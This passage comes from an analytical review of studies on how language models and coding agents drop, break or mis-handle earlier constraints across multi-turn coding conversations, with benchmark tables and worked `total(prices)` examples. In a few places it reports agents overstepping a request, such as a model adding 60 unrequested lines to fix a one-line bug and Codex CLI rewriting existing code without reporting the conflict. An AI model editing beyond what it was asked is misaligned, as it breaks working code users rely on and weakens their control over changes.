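The effect of length is harder to isolate when the longer tasks are also different tasks. In the later design of CodeIF-Bench, the first message averages 43.8 tokens for standalone tasks and about 9,600 for tasks that depend on other code in the same file, because it includes the code the model needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) solves 60.0% of the tasks in both sets at turn 1, but its results on the two sets soon diverge. IA covers only the newest instruction, while CA appears to require every instruction so far.

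| Turn | Standalone: IA | Standalone: CA | Repository: IA | Repository: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 48.6% | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 61.4% | 35.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 65.2% | 35.7% | 52.5% | 5.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on repository tasks to the long context, which they believe interferes with models and makes them forget earlier instructions sooner. They also find a higher forgetting ratio on these tasks. But much of the CA gap would exist even if models forgot nothing. From turn 2 to turn 6, Claude's IA averages 68% on standalone tasks and 48% on repository tasks. If each success were independent, multiplying the six IA values would give a CA of about 9% on standalone tasks and 1.5% on repository tasks. The observed values are higher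 because successes cluster in easier tasks, but the ratio between the two sets is similar, at about seven to one compared with the expected six to one.

So the failures begin with the newest instruction, which the model has just read. Length could still be the reason, but the two sets differ in several other ways. The standalone tasks are mostly basic Python problems, while the repository tasks require calls to existing code and include the two types of instruction about using it. The follow-up instructions in the repository set are also longer, averaging 30.0 tokens compared with 17.2. The repository set has only 40 tasks, so Claude's 5.0% at turn 6 represents two programs.

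Context length alone does not easily explain Claude's results, because all 9,600 tokens are present from turn 1, when Claude does as well as on the short tasks. Either the added text did not hurt its performance at that point, or the repository tasks were easier for Claude in some other way. GPT-4o does start lower, scoring 35.0% on repository tasks against 61.4% on standalone ones, and its CA reaches zero at turn 6. DeepSeek-V3 follows the newest instruction in 62.5% of repository tasks at turn 3, more often than it solves the basic task at turn 1. Wang and colleagues also built 14 tasks of about 28,000 tokens that draw on several files, but left them out of the main experiment because most models failed them in preliminary tests.

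### Longer input with nothing new to do

A cleaner test keeps the task the same and adds irrelevant filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) did this with HumanEval and three other kinds of problem. The HumanEval input gave the function's header and description, then filler (either Paul Graham essays or blank space), then the instruction to write the code. A separate run checked whether the model could still find the relevant text by having it recite the original problem word for word.

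Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (version 0.3, 2024), solved fewer problems as the input grew, even when they could still recite the problems. With longer inputs, Mistral recited HumanEval problems better but wrote worse code. At 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy on these questions dropped by 24.2%.

The larger models lost much less on code. The table shows the change in their HumanEval scores, in percentage points, as the blank space grew.

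| Model | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 90.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini | 86.0% | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so GPT-4o's largest loss is five problems. Gemini loses most with the shortest filler, which would be unexpected if length were the main cause. The Claude figures may be unreliable. Du and colleagues print the same four values for Claude on a variable-summing task, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error, though the values are consistent with a set of 164 problems.

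The experiment tests one coding task at a time, without accumulated constraints. Its main lesson for cases where constraints do accumulate is that recalling a requirement and obeying it are separate abilities. A model asked to revise `total(prices)` might list "no imports" among its constraints and still write an import statement. Asking a model to list its constraints just after it breaks one would show how often it can still recall the one it broke.

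### Attention to the prompt

A common explanation for lost constraints is that the model's attention to them weakens as the text grows. The proposed mechanism runs as follows:

1. A model writes code one token at a time. For each new token, it processes the conversation and the code it has written so far.
2. Its attention layers decide how much each earlier token contributes. Within each attention calculation, the weights add up to one.
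3. Each new line of code adds tokens that compete for this fixed total, so the share left for the constraint tends to shrink.
4. The constraint then has less influence on the next token, and the model is more likely to continue with patterns from recent code.

The arithmetic depends on how strongly the model favours the constraint. Suppose the constraint takes up *m* of *n* tokens, and the model scores each of its tokens higher than the others by an amount Δ. The constraint's share of the attention is then

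$$\text{share} = \frac{m e^{\Delta}}{m e^{\Delta} + (n-m)}$$

With no preference (Δ = 0), a 20-token constraint gets 20% of the attention in a 100-token text and 2% in a 1,000-token text. With Δ = 3, it still gets about 29% at 1,000 tokens. More text therefore weakens a constraint only if the model's preference for it is too weak.

*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) presents a method for counteracting this weakening. The user marks the important words in the prompt, and the method amplifies their influence on each token the model generates. For example, in the request "count the number of uppercase vowels", the user might mark "uppercase vowels" so that the program does not also count lowercase ones. If amplification prevents an error, the marked words had too little influence on the code, but that influence may have been too small from the start rather than declining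 as the code grew.

Two other experiments suggest that weakening attention is not a complete explanation. Du and colleagues blocked their models from attending to the filler, so it could not draw attention away from the problem, but performance still fell by a similar amount. Performance also fell when the relevant text came directly before the question, so the distance between the two is not the whole cause either. Li and colleagues looked for internal signals in Qwen3-14B that distinguish influential replies from irrelevant ones. The amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish them. Shifts in attention to the model's earlier replies did for function calls, but not for code.

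None of these tests tracked a stated constraint as a program grew. An experimenter could do so by measuring the model's attention to "no imports" at each turn and checking whether it fell before the model first broke the rule. Even then, attention would have to predict the violation better than the content of the new request does. A request for square roots, for example, could lead the model to import a library even if its attention to the rule had not fallen.

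### Rules for a whole session

Coding agents often receive their lasting constraints in a project file, such as `AGENTS.md`, that they load at the start of a session. These rules are among the oldest text in the context, and the agent's edits, test results and error messages accumulate after them. If compliance falls as the context grows or as a rule gets older, agents should be especially likely to break these rules.

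The security policies in MT-Sec offer a small test of where to put a standing rule. Each policy describes a vulnerability, its risks and ways to avoid it. Rawal and colleagues placed the policy in the system prompt (the instructions before the user's first message), the first turn, the last turn, or all three turns of the expansion conversations. The table shows the share of programs that were correct and secure.

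| Model | No policy | System prompt | First turn | Last turn | Every turn | One prompt with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30.6% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 54.5% |
| o3 | 31.0% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 33.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.0% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 25.5% | 28.5% | 41.1% |

A policy in the system prompt, the closest equivalent to a project file, raises the three OpenAI models' scores by about 2 points and lowers DeepSeek-V3's by about 2. The OpenAI models do best when the policy comes last, as expected if recent text has more influence. DeepSeek-V3 does better with the policy in the first turn than in the last, so this advantage is not general. The differences between positions are also small. With 792 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, though using the same tasks throughout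 makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than this figure suggests.

Wherever the security policy is placed, multi-turn results stay well below single-prompt results, even those obtained without a policy. For example, o4-mini reaches 49.4% from one prompt without a policy, but at most 35.5% over three turns with one. Most of the programs that stop passing under expansion fail their correctness tests, which a security reminder would not be expected to fix.

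A three-turn test is a poor substitute for observing an agent over an afternoon of work. McMillan found no detectable effect of a configuration file's length on compliance, but varying the file's length doesn't test the effect of a longer session, in which the agent also accumulates its own code and tool output.

A direct test would give an agent the same rule file and the same final request after sessions of different lengths, with identical project files each time. Any difference in compliance would then come from the session's history, not the state of the code. The experimenter would also need to record whether the rules were still in the model's input, because some agent programs summarise old messages when a session grows too long. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule is missing from the input unless the agent reads the file again.

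## How new code breaks earlier requirements

A model can break an earlier requirement through forgetting or interference. In forgetting, it loses track of the requirement and writes new code without regard to it. In interference, the code it writes for the latest request breaks the earlier requirement, even though one program could meet both. Repeating the requirement should help mainly against forgetting. Interference appears to be the more common cause in short Python functions, but its lead is less certain than the published shares suggest.

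### The same tests after every turn

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an eight-turn conversation around each of 542 short Python tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The first message contained the task, and the seven later ones asked for changes that preserved what earlier turns had established. These seven requests had the same wording for every task, apart from function and class names. After every turn, they reran the task's original tests. When turn 6 converted the function into a class, a script adapted how the tests called the code but left the expected results unchanged.

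The table gives the average share of original tests that the code passes.

| Turn | Request | GPT-4o (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | Qwen3-32B (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original task | 90.2% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| 2 | Input validation and error handling | 79.9% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 62.8% | 71.3% | 63.0% |
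| 3 | Broader input, such as numbers given as strings | 75.9% | 80.4% | 63.5% | 49.5% | 24.7% | 49.5% |
| 4 | Caching (storing results for reuse) | 75.1% | 78.4% | 62.4% | 59.3% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| 5 | New functionality | 75.1% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 63.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| 6 | Restructuring into a class | 74.9% | 78.5% | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.8% | 47.4% |
| 7 | Logging or call statistics | 74.8% | 78.3% | 58.8% | 59.7% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
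| 8 | Faster algorithm | 72.4% | 75.8% | 55.0% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 31.6% |

Five of the six models lose the most points at turn 2 or 3. For GPT-4o, those two turns account for 14.3 of the 17.8 points it loses overall, and for DeepSeek-V3, 7.2 of 11.8. Llama loses the most at turn 8, where it drops 16 points, but it loses almost 27 over turns 2 and 3 combined.

Ma and colleagues write that no model shows a sustained recovery, but their figures for the two reasoning models do not fit that description well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B drops by 47 points at turn 3 and regains 32 of them by turn 6, while Qwen3-32B regains 17 points over the same turns. Part of the drop may come from how the experiment collects the code. It runs the last marked block of Python in the reply or, if there is none, the entire reply. A reply that ended before the model reached its code would therefore be run as code and fail.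 For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, the average length of the text that was run jumps from 47 lines to 175 at turn 3, which would fit this explanation.

DeepSeek-V3 starts below GPT-4o and finishes above it. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that first-turn performance does not predict resilience. But the two models are never more than 5 points apart, and DeepSeek-V3's first-turn score ranged from 87.6% to 91.2% over four runs with the same prompts. Such noise is much too small to explain the contrast with Llama.

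Initial failures cannot explain the decline either. On tasks where the first program passed every test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 failed at least one test by turn 8 46% to 48% of the time, and failed all of them 2% to 3% of the time. Llama failed at least one in 82% of these tasks and all of them in 34%. The two Qwen models failed at least one in just over half, but their median pass rate was still about 98%. In these models, a function that regresses therefore typically mishandles a few inputs but otherwise works. The decline is larger on longer tasks. DeepSeek-V3 lost about 20 points where the benchmark's own solution has at least nine lines, and 11 where it has at most three.

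The tests cover only the original task, not the seven added requirements. A model that ignored every request up to turn 5 would keep a perfect score, and one that dropped the input validation at turn 6 would not score any lower as long as the original behaviour still worked.

### Failure classes in 384 programs

Ma and colleagues sampled 384 programs that failed at least one test. Four annotators compared each program with the last version that had passed, read the failed tests and the request, and labeled the failure with a single root cause. The shares below exclude 48 failures from turn 1, where there was no earlier code to break.

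| Class | Failure | Meaning | Cases | Share of 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between turns | Over-guarding | New validation rejects input that the task allows | 110 | 32.7% |
| | Semantic collision | New logic contradicts old logic and gives wrong results | 102 | 30.4% |
| | Two interface and integration faults | Parts of the code no longer fit together | 2 | 0.6% |
| Context loss | Context loss | The model forgets or overwrites an earlier constraint | 63 | 18.8% |
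| | Partial recall | The function's outline survives but its details do not | 18 | 5.4% |
| Accumulation | Complexity collapse | The code outgrows the model's capacity, with syntax errors or truncation | 38 | 11.3% |
| | Omission | The model silently drops code while rewriting the program | 3 | 0.9% |

Conflict between turns accounts for 64% of failures after the first turn, context loss for 24% and accumulation for 12%. The published shares (55.7%, 21.1% and 10.7%) are lower because their total includes first-turn failures.

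The 48 first-turn failures are exactly one eighth of the sample, so the sample probably contains the same number of failures from each of the eight turns. If so, turns 2 and 3, the requests for validation and broader input, account for 29% of the later failures but 54% of the over-guarding. This ties over-guarding closely to those requests. Half of the semantic collisions follow requests for new functionality or better performance, which make up three of the seven later turns (43%), so semantic collisions are spread fairly evenly over the conversation.

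These are shares of failing programs, so the same mistake can be counted more than once. If a model adds a faulty check at turn 2 and never removes it, that mistake could be sampled at every turn from 2 to 8. Errors in the original program can persist in the same way. Judging from the published counts, up to 37% of the programs that fail at turn 8 belong to tasks that the model had already got wrong at turn 1. The label for an initial error is available only at turn 1, so annotators had to give such errors a different label at later turns.

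### Over-guarding and semantic collision in `total(prices)`

Suppose the first version of the function adds up the items and returns 0 for an empty list, as constraint 1 requires:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for item in prices:
        result += item
    return result
```

The user now adds constraint 2, a `TypeError` on non-numeric items. The model responds with more validation than the user requested:

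```python
def total(prices):
    if not isinstance(prices, list) or not prices:
        raise ValueError("prices must be a non-empty list")
    result = 0
    for item in prices:
        if not isinstance(item, (int, float)):
            raise TypeError("prices must be numbers")
        result += item
    return result
```

The check inside the loop does what constraint 2 requires. The check above the loop is over-guarding, because `total([])` used to return 0 and now raises an error. It also rejects a tuple such as `(3, 4)`, which the first version accepted. That is a regression only if the task allows tuples, which short task descriptions often don't specify. Deleting the first check restores compliance with constraint 1 without affecting constraint 2.

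For a semantic collision, start from that repaired version and add constraint 3, which requires the function to accept numeric strings:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for item in prices:
        if isinstance(item, str):
            item = float(item)
        if not isinstance(item, (int, float)):
            raise TypeError("prices must be numbers")
        result += item
    return result
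```

The old check is still there, word for word. But the new conversion runs first, and `float("abc")` raises `ValueError` before the program reaches the check, so constraint 2 no longer holds for strings. The model has deleted nothing. It could satisfy both constraints by catching the `ValueError` and raising a `TypeError` instead:

```python
        if isinstance(item, str):
            try:
                item = float(item)
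            except ValueError:
                raise TypeError("prices must be numbers")
```

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the original tests could detect the over-guarding because the first request required returning 0 for an empty list. They would miss the semantic collision because it breaks a rule added at turn 2.

The examples also show how hard it is to tell from code why a model broke a constraint. A model might reject the empty list because it has lost track of constraint 1 or because it treats an empty list as bad input despite that constraint, and the resulting program is the same in both cases.

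### Which lines the model edits

Wang and colleagues give another explanation for broken requirements. They conclude that, in their conversations with test feedback, models concentrate on the current instruction and misjudge how much of the code to change. A model then alters code that was already correct and appears to have forgotten an instruction. The main evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and DeepSeek-V3 follow new instructions comparatively well but also break a growing share of the instructions they had already met. Claude's forgetting ratio on standalone functions exceeds 40% in rounds 13 and 14.

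That evidence is indirect because it consists of scores rather than comparisons between successive versions of the code. A rising forgetting ratio could also have other causes, and Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in conversations without feedback to long context. In addition, a conversation reaches round 13 only if the model has needed a lot of feedback, so the late rounds probably contain the tasks on which it breaks earlier requirements most often.

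Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured the edits directly, although only for one-off bug repairs. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, so the smallest possible repair was known and never touched more than two lines. They then took the share of the function's tokens that the model changed and subtracted the share that the smallest repair would change. For GPT-5.5 (2026) at high reasoning effort, this excess averaged 0.299, or about 30% of the function, among repairs that passed the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) had less than a quarter of that excess. To fix a one-line bug in one case, GPT-5.4 (2026) deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation that neither the request nor the tests required.

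Some current models change far more than they need to, and some of the code they add is the kind found in over-guarding. This is at least partly a default rather than an inability to find the right lines, because the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 when the prompt also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible. But a large edit doesn't necessarily break anything. Zhu and colleagues calculate the excess only for repairs that pass all the tests, and the type of bug with the largest excess also had one of the highest repair rates, at 87.4%.

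The eight-turn conversations show the same pattern. Turn 6 asks for the entire program to be restructured, which could easily disturb working lines, yet GPT-4o loses 0.2 points there, Llama loses 0.4 and DeepSeek-V3 loses nothing. These models lose between 6 and 13 points at turn 2, even though they can meet that request by adding checks around the existing lines. The amount of rewriting therefore predicts the damage poorly. It matters more whether the request changes how the program treats its inputs.

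Misjudged edits explain well how a model overwrites an earlier constraint. They explain over-guarding and the collision above less well, because there the new lines can cause the failure even when every old line is unchanged. The explanation covers these cases only if it also includes misjudging how much new behaviour to add.

### Breakage in real coding conversations

Fixed requests do not resemble what users type. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 378 real coding conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The assistants in WildChat were versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (both 2023), while LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models. Annotators sorted the problems that hinder a conversation, called interaction smells, into nine types.

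| What goes wrong | Problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Ambiguous instruction | 3.84% |
| | Incomplete instruction | 4.39% |
| Earlier instructions | Omission of something required | 38.35% |
| | Violation of a prohibition | 3.22% |
| Earlier replies | Breakdown of functionality that worked | 28.63% |
| | Repetition of the previous reply | 11.06% |
| | Contradiction of an earlier statement | 7.37% |
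| | Wrong call to a function from an earlier turn | 6.67% |
| | Return of a bug that had been fixed | 1.10% |

The shares add up to 104.6% because one round can have several problems. A total so close to 100% suggests that they are shares of the rounds with a problem, not of all rounds.

The categories describe what went wrong, not why, and an omission can involve an instruction the model never followed. So although omission is more common than breakdown here, this doesn't necessarily reverse the pattern from the fixed conversations. In one example, a user lists the steps for building a model that predicts house prices, including data cleaning, and then asks for the code. The model leaves out data cleaning, which is an omission but not a regression, because no working code has broken.

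An example of breakdown is closer to the failures in `total(prices)`. The user wants a program that sends an HTML email through a proxy. The first version formats the email correctly but does not use the proxy. When the user asks for a proxy tunnel, the model rewrites the script and reduces the email to plain text. An annotator using Ma and colleagues' categories might well classify this as context loss, because that category includes overwriting. The 28.63% and the 64% therefore measure different things.

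In a third example, the user sets rules for the conversation and the model confirms each one. The user's next message contains code and an instruction not to repeat the imports, but the model repeats them. Losing old text cannot explain this violation, because the rule was in the newest message.

Zhang and colleagues also ran six newer models in simulated conversations, with GPT-4 as the user. Omission was the most common problem for every model, from 50.0% for DeepSeek-Chat (2025) to 78.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Breakdown ranged from 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-32B (2024). The procedure favours omission because a conversation continues only while the code fails part of a checklist. Each new message lists the failures, so a requirement that the model keeps missing can be counted in several rounds. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, helped with the labelling. The table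 of results shows GPT-4o repeating itself in 48.8% of cases, but the text gives 25.4%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that breakdowns occur because a model, without an explicit limit, interprets a local request as allowing it to rewrite the whole program. Wang and colleagues propose a similar cause. Both groups infer the cause from the failures and do not measure the edits.

### How far interference outweighs forgetting

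In the sample of 336 later failures, 214 were labeled as conflict between turns and 81 as context loss. The annotators were unanimous on 277 of all 384 programs, and a senior researcher decided the 42 cases in which no label had a majority. Even if all 42 were labeled as conflict but should have been labeled as context loss, conflict would still lead by 172 to 123.

A larger uncertainty is how much of the conflict comes from the choice of requests. Every conversation asks for validation at turn 2, which invites over-guarding. The request asks the model to preserve earlier requirements, but the model has to work out which inputs the task allows. Without the 110 cases of over-guarding, conflict would lead context loss by only 104 to 81, and relabeling 12 cases from conflict to context loss would reverse the order. A conversation made up mostly of style rules might produce a very different mix.

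As in CodeIF-Bench, the requests come in a fixed order, which makes the effect of each one harder to judge. Validation is always the first change, when there is the most working behaviour to break. If the fragile programs fail at turns 2 and 3, the later requests are applied to a sturdier set of programs and seem less harmful than they are.

Some failures may occur because a later request contradicts the original task, so no program can meet both. The turn 3 request, to convert numbers given as strings, goes to all 542 tasks, including any that work on text. A function that reverses a string should turn `"120"` into `"021"`, but a version that first converts its input to a number can return 21. Such failures are different from interference, where the code combines compatible requirements poorly.

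Forgetting is unlikely to show up in these results. GPT-4o writes about 370 lines of code on average across all eight turns, far less text than an agent handles in a long session. The original tests also check only the turn 1 requirement, which is already built into the code. If a model forgets the logging or validation rule, the tests fail only if the original behaviour also breaks. The annotators saw only programs that failed those tests, so they couldn't count other cases of forgetting.

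Because each case has only one label, the counts could understate or overstate interference. Context loss includes constraints that the model "forgets or overwrites", so some of its 81 cases may be interference. For example, a bare `float(item)` that replaces the type check in `total(prices)` could be labeled as context loss or semantic collision. Some of the 214 conflicts may also have begun with a forgotten requirement. Restating earlier requirements before each turn recovered less of the loss than rerunning the old tests and retrying after a failure. This result supports interference and does not depend on the labels.

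Asking a model what it remembers gives more direct evidence. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) did this in conversations where models developed research ideas under a brief with fixed constraints. When asked at the end to restate the brief, the models were 97.3% accurate on average, yet several had violated constraints they could restate. In the 314 conversations that drifted from the brief under pressure from the user, the first sign of drift appeared by turn 2 in 72% and by turn 3 in 95%. Drift this early is hard to explain as a gradual fading of old instructions. But a model that can recite a constraint when asked may not have used it in its earlier answers, and writing code may differ from developing research ideas.

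### Agents that see the code but not the conversation

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models by having coding agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own files from the stage before, but not the earlier conversation. It therefore has no earlier instructions to remember and must work out from the code which behaviour to preserve. The benchmark then runs the new stage's tests along with all those from earlier stages.

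The second column gives the share of stages at which the code passes every new test, and the third gives the share at which it also passes all the old ones. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how often code that passes every new test fails an older one.

| Model (all 2026) | New tests passed | New and old tests passed | Old test failed despite success on the new stage |
|---|---|---|---|
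| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 14.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 26.0% | 11.2% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9% | 9.7% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 8.2% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.9% | 10.7% | 43% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 9.7% | 30% |

For GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, 26 of the 55 stages with correct new code failed tests of older behaviour. The agent may never have met some of those older requirements, so the last column is an upper limit on how often new code broke something. That column also includes first stages, which have no older tests to fail.

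The way the agents extend their programs creates more opportunities for new code to break earlier requirements. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. In a code-search program, for example, one function grew to 117 lines, with separate branches for each kind of rule inside a single loop. Changing how the program handles one kind of rule then means editing a function that also handles all the others.

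## When a later instruction contradicts an earlier one

Dropping an old constraint is a mistake only if the constraint still applies. Users refine their rules, withdraw them, and sometimes give new ones that contradict earlier ones. A score that checks the code against every instruction so far doesn't distinguish between these changes, so it can count a model as having forgotten a constraint when the model was following a later instruction.

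### Narrowing, replacement and contradiction

In `total(prices)`, constraint 3 (accept numeric strings) narrows constraint 2 (raise `TypeError` on non-numeric items). A model given only constraint 2 could reasonably reject `"3.5"`. Constraint 3 exempts such strings, but `"abc"` and `None` must still raise the error, so one program can satisfy both constraints.

An explicit replacement withdraws the old rule in so many words, for example "Skip non-numeric items instead of raising `TypeError`". This program complies:

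```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for item in prices:
        try:
            result += float(item)
        except (TypeError, ValueError):
            continue
    return result
```

The third case is an unannounced contradiction. The user writes only "Skip invalid items" and doesn't mention the `TypeError`. If "invalid" covers `"abc"`, the call `total([2, "abc"])` must both raise an error and return 2, which is impossible. If the user meant only negative prices, the two instructions are compatible. The model therefore has to determine whether the instructions conflict before it can resolve the conflict.

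| Relation | Later message | `total([2, "3.5"])` | `total([2, "abc"])` | What a checker should count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Accept numeric strings | 5.5 | `TypeError` | Both constraints, minus any old test that treats `"3.5"` as an error |
| Explicit replacement | Skip non-numeric items instead of raising `TypeError` | 5.5 | 2 | The new constraint; a `TypeError` is a relapse into the old one |
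| Unannounced contradiction | Skip invalid items | 5.5 | 2 or `TypeError` | Which instruction the code follows, and whether the model points out the conflict |

A checker that keeps every old test gives misleading scores. Suppose a program meets all five constraints and the sixth message is "Skip invalid items", meaning non-numeric ones. Skipping them breaks constraint 2, so no program can meet all six. A model that obeys the message has a CA of 5/6 and a forgetting ratio of 1/5. A model that ignores it has the same CA but a forgetting ratio of zero. The model that obeys scores better only on IA.

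### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks avoid the problem by removing contradictions. Wang and colleagues order the instructions in CodeIF-Bench to prevent conflicts, with functionality extension last. They report IA but not CA for that final turn because, they argue, no code can pass both the extension's tests and the others.

Some extensions change what existing calls return. In one of their examples, a function removes from one string every character that appears in another, and the user then asks for it to ignore case. When removing `"a"` from `"Apple"`, the original function returns `"Apple"` and the extended one returns `"pple"`. But adding an optional discount to `total(prices)` would leave every existing call unchanged. In Ma and colleagues' eight-turn conversations, GPT-4o's average score on the original tests was the same before and after the request for new functionality,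 which suggests that many extensions are compatible with what came before.

The exclusion hides how many other constraints a model drops when a later instruction cancels one. A request to skip invalid items cancels the requirement to raise a `TypeError`, but the ban on imports and the requirement to annotate parameters still apply. Without a CA for the last turn, a program that drops all three looks as good as one that drops only the `TypeError`.

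The remaining score, IA, is also based on the assumption that the latest instruction should take priority. On standalone functions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2024) follow the extension request in 55.4% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) in 26.2%. Claude may have written the extension badly more often or protected the old behaviour more often, but IA is zero in both cases.

A better method, which EvoCode-Bench uses, is to retire only the tests whose expected result has changed.

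*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests contradictory instructions separately. Curators checked that the constraints within each of its 217 main tasks for coding agents are consistent. A further 32 tasks each contain exactly one pair of contradictory instructions from two different sources, so a run shows which source the agent followed. This scheme is clearer than an ordinary compliance score, but its two outcomes do not cover an agent that mixes the instructions or asks about them.

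### Rules that change over time

Explicit changes are easier to score because the correct final state is known. *From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduces *MemoryCode*, a dataset built to test such changes. It simulates a mentor who gives a new employee coding rules over as many as 100 sessions. Of the 51 rules, such as a required prefix for function names, 16 can change up to eight times. The model then writes a short program, and a text-pattern check tests it against the current version of the rule.

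GPT-4o followed about 90% of the rules when it received each one alone, but only 30% in histories of more than 15 sessions. In one example, the mentor first asked for variable names ending in `_n` and later changed the suffix to `_z`, but GPT-4o kept using `_n`.

Across the five models tested, all from 2024, scores were lower for rules that had changed more times. History length probably explains part of this. Long histories contain about 17 rule changes on average and short ones 1.4, so the most frequently changed rules must come mostly from long histories. Irrelevant conversation does not seem to be the main cause, because Command R+ did almost as badly when it received only the sequence of rules and changes. Most of these failures are hard to interpret because the check does not record whether the model used an outdated version of the rule or no version at all.

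Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, measured how often models still follow a rule after it is withdrawn. In each conversation, the model is given a basic Python task and asked to include several empty helper functions, then one of those requirements is withdrawn. If that helper still appears in the final program, it counts as a relapse. When unrelated messages came before the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B (2025) relapsed in 1.1% of programs with two helper requirements, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Qwen3-Max (2025) and Kimi K2.7 Code (2026) never relapsed in about 600 programs each.

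Confusion among the requirements is a more likely cause of at least part of the rise than gradual forgetting. Qwen3-8B had to keep track of which of eight nearly identical requirements the user had cancelled, which would be harder than telling a rule about error handling from a rule about imports. The relapse does not look like gradual forgetting because it was already present in 23.3% of programs immediately after the withdrawal and did not grow measurably over later turns. The model also could not have copied the helper from its own earlier program, since it wrote code only once, at the end.

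Two studies of general dialogue add some evidence, though neither tests code. In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), users add, amend and revoke formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) went back to following 11.0% of the revoked or superseded rules. After training, the model could list the current active and withdrawn rules exactly at 92% of turns, yet its relapse rate rose to 25.8%, another case in which a model could state the rules but did not always follow them.

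The wording of the withdrawal also matters. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained Llama model a correct list of rules that named the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading, it relapsed 33.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% when the list contained only the active rules. Mentioning an old rule seems to have prompted the model to apply it. But in Zhu's coding conversations, a one-sentence reminder of the withdrawal cut relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it is unclear which result would carry over to an ordinary coding conversation.

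*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) compared adding rules with replacing them in general conversations of 50 turns. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell by 63% from the first turn to the last when rules accumulated to a maximum of three. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then fell faster than it had at the start.

Stricter scoring after additions explains part of the difference, because a turn must satisfy every active rule, and additions leave as many as three active while a replacement leaves one. Canaverde and colleagues also score only active rules, so a response that follows the new rule passes even if it still follows the old one.

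### What coding models do with a contradiction

When the contradiction is in the task description, models often write code without detecting it. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) altered descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, then had code models classify descriptions as clear or unclear. Their Matthews correlation coefficients ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

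In one case, a task about the volume of a triangular prism required both code and a written formula but allowed only one output. The model returned both. A similar combination for `total(prices)` would be a `strict` option that raises `TypeError` when on and skips bad items when off. That preserves both behaviours, but the default still has to favour one of the user's instructions.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested newer models on conflicts between a written rule and existing code. In each of 40 small Python projects, the instruction file specified one convention and the code consistently used another, for example `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. The agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol (both 2026), then had to add a feature. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file included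 a sentence telling the agent to follow the code in such conflicts and report every inconsistency.

| Agent | Sentence giving the code precedence | Choices that matched the code | Runs that reported the conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code | yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | no | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 |
| Codex CLI | yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 |

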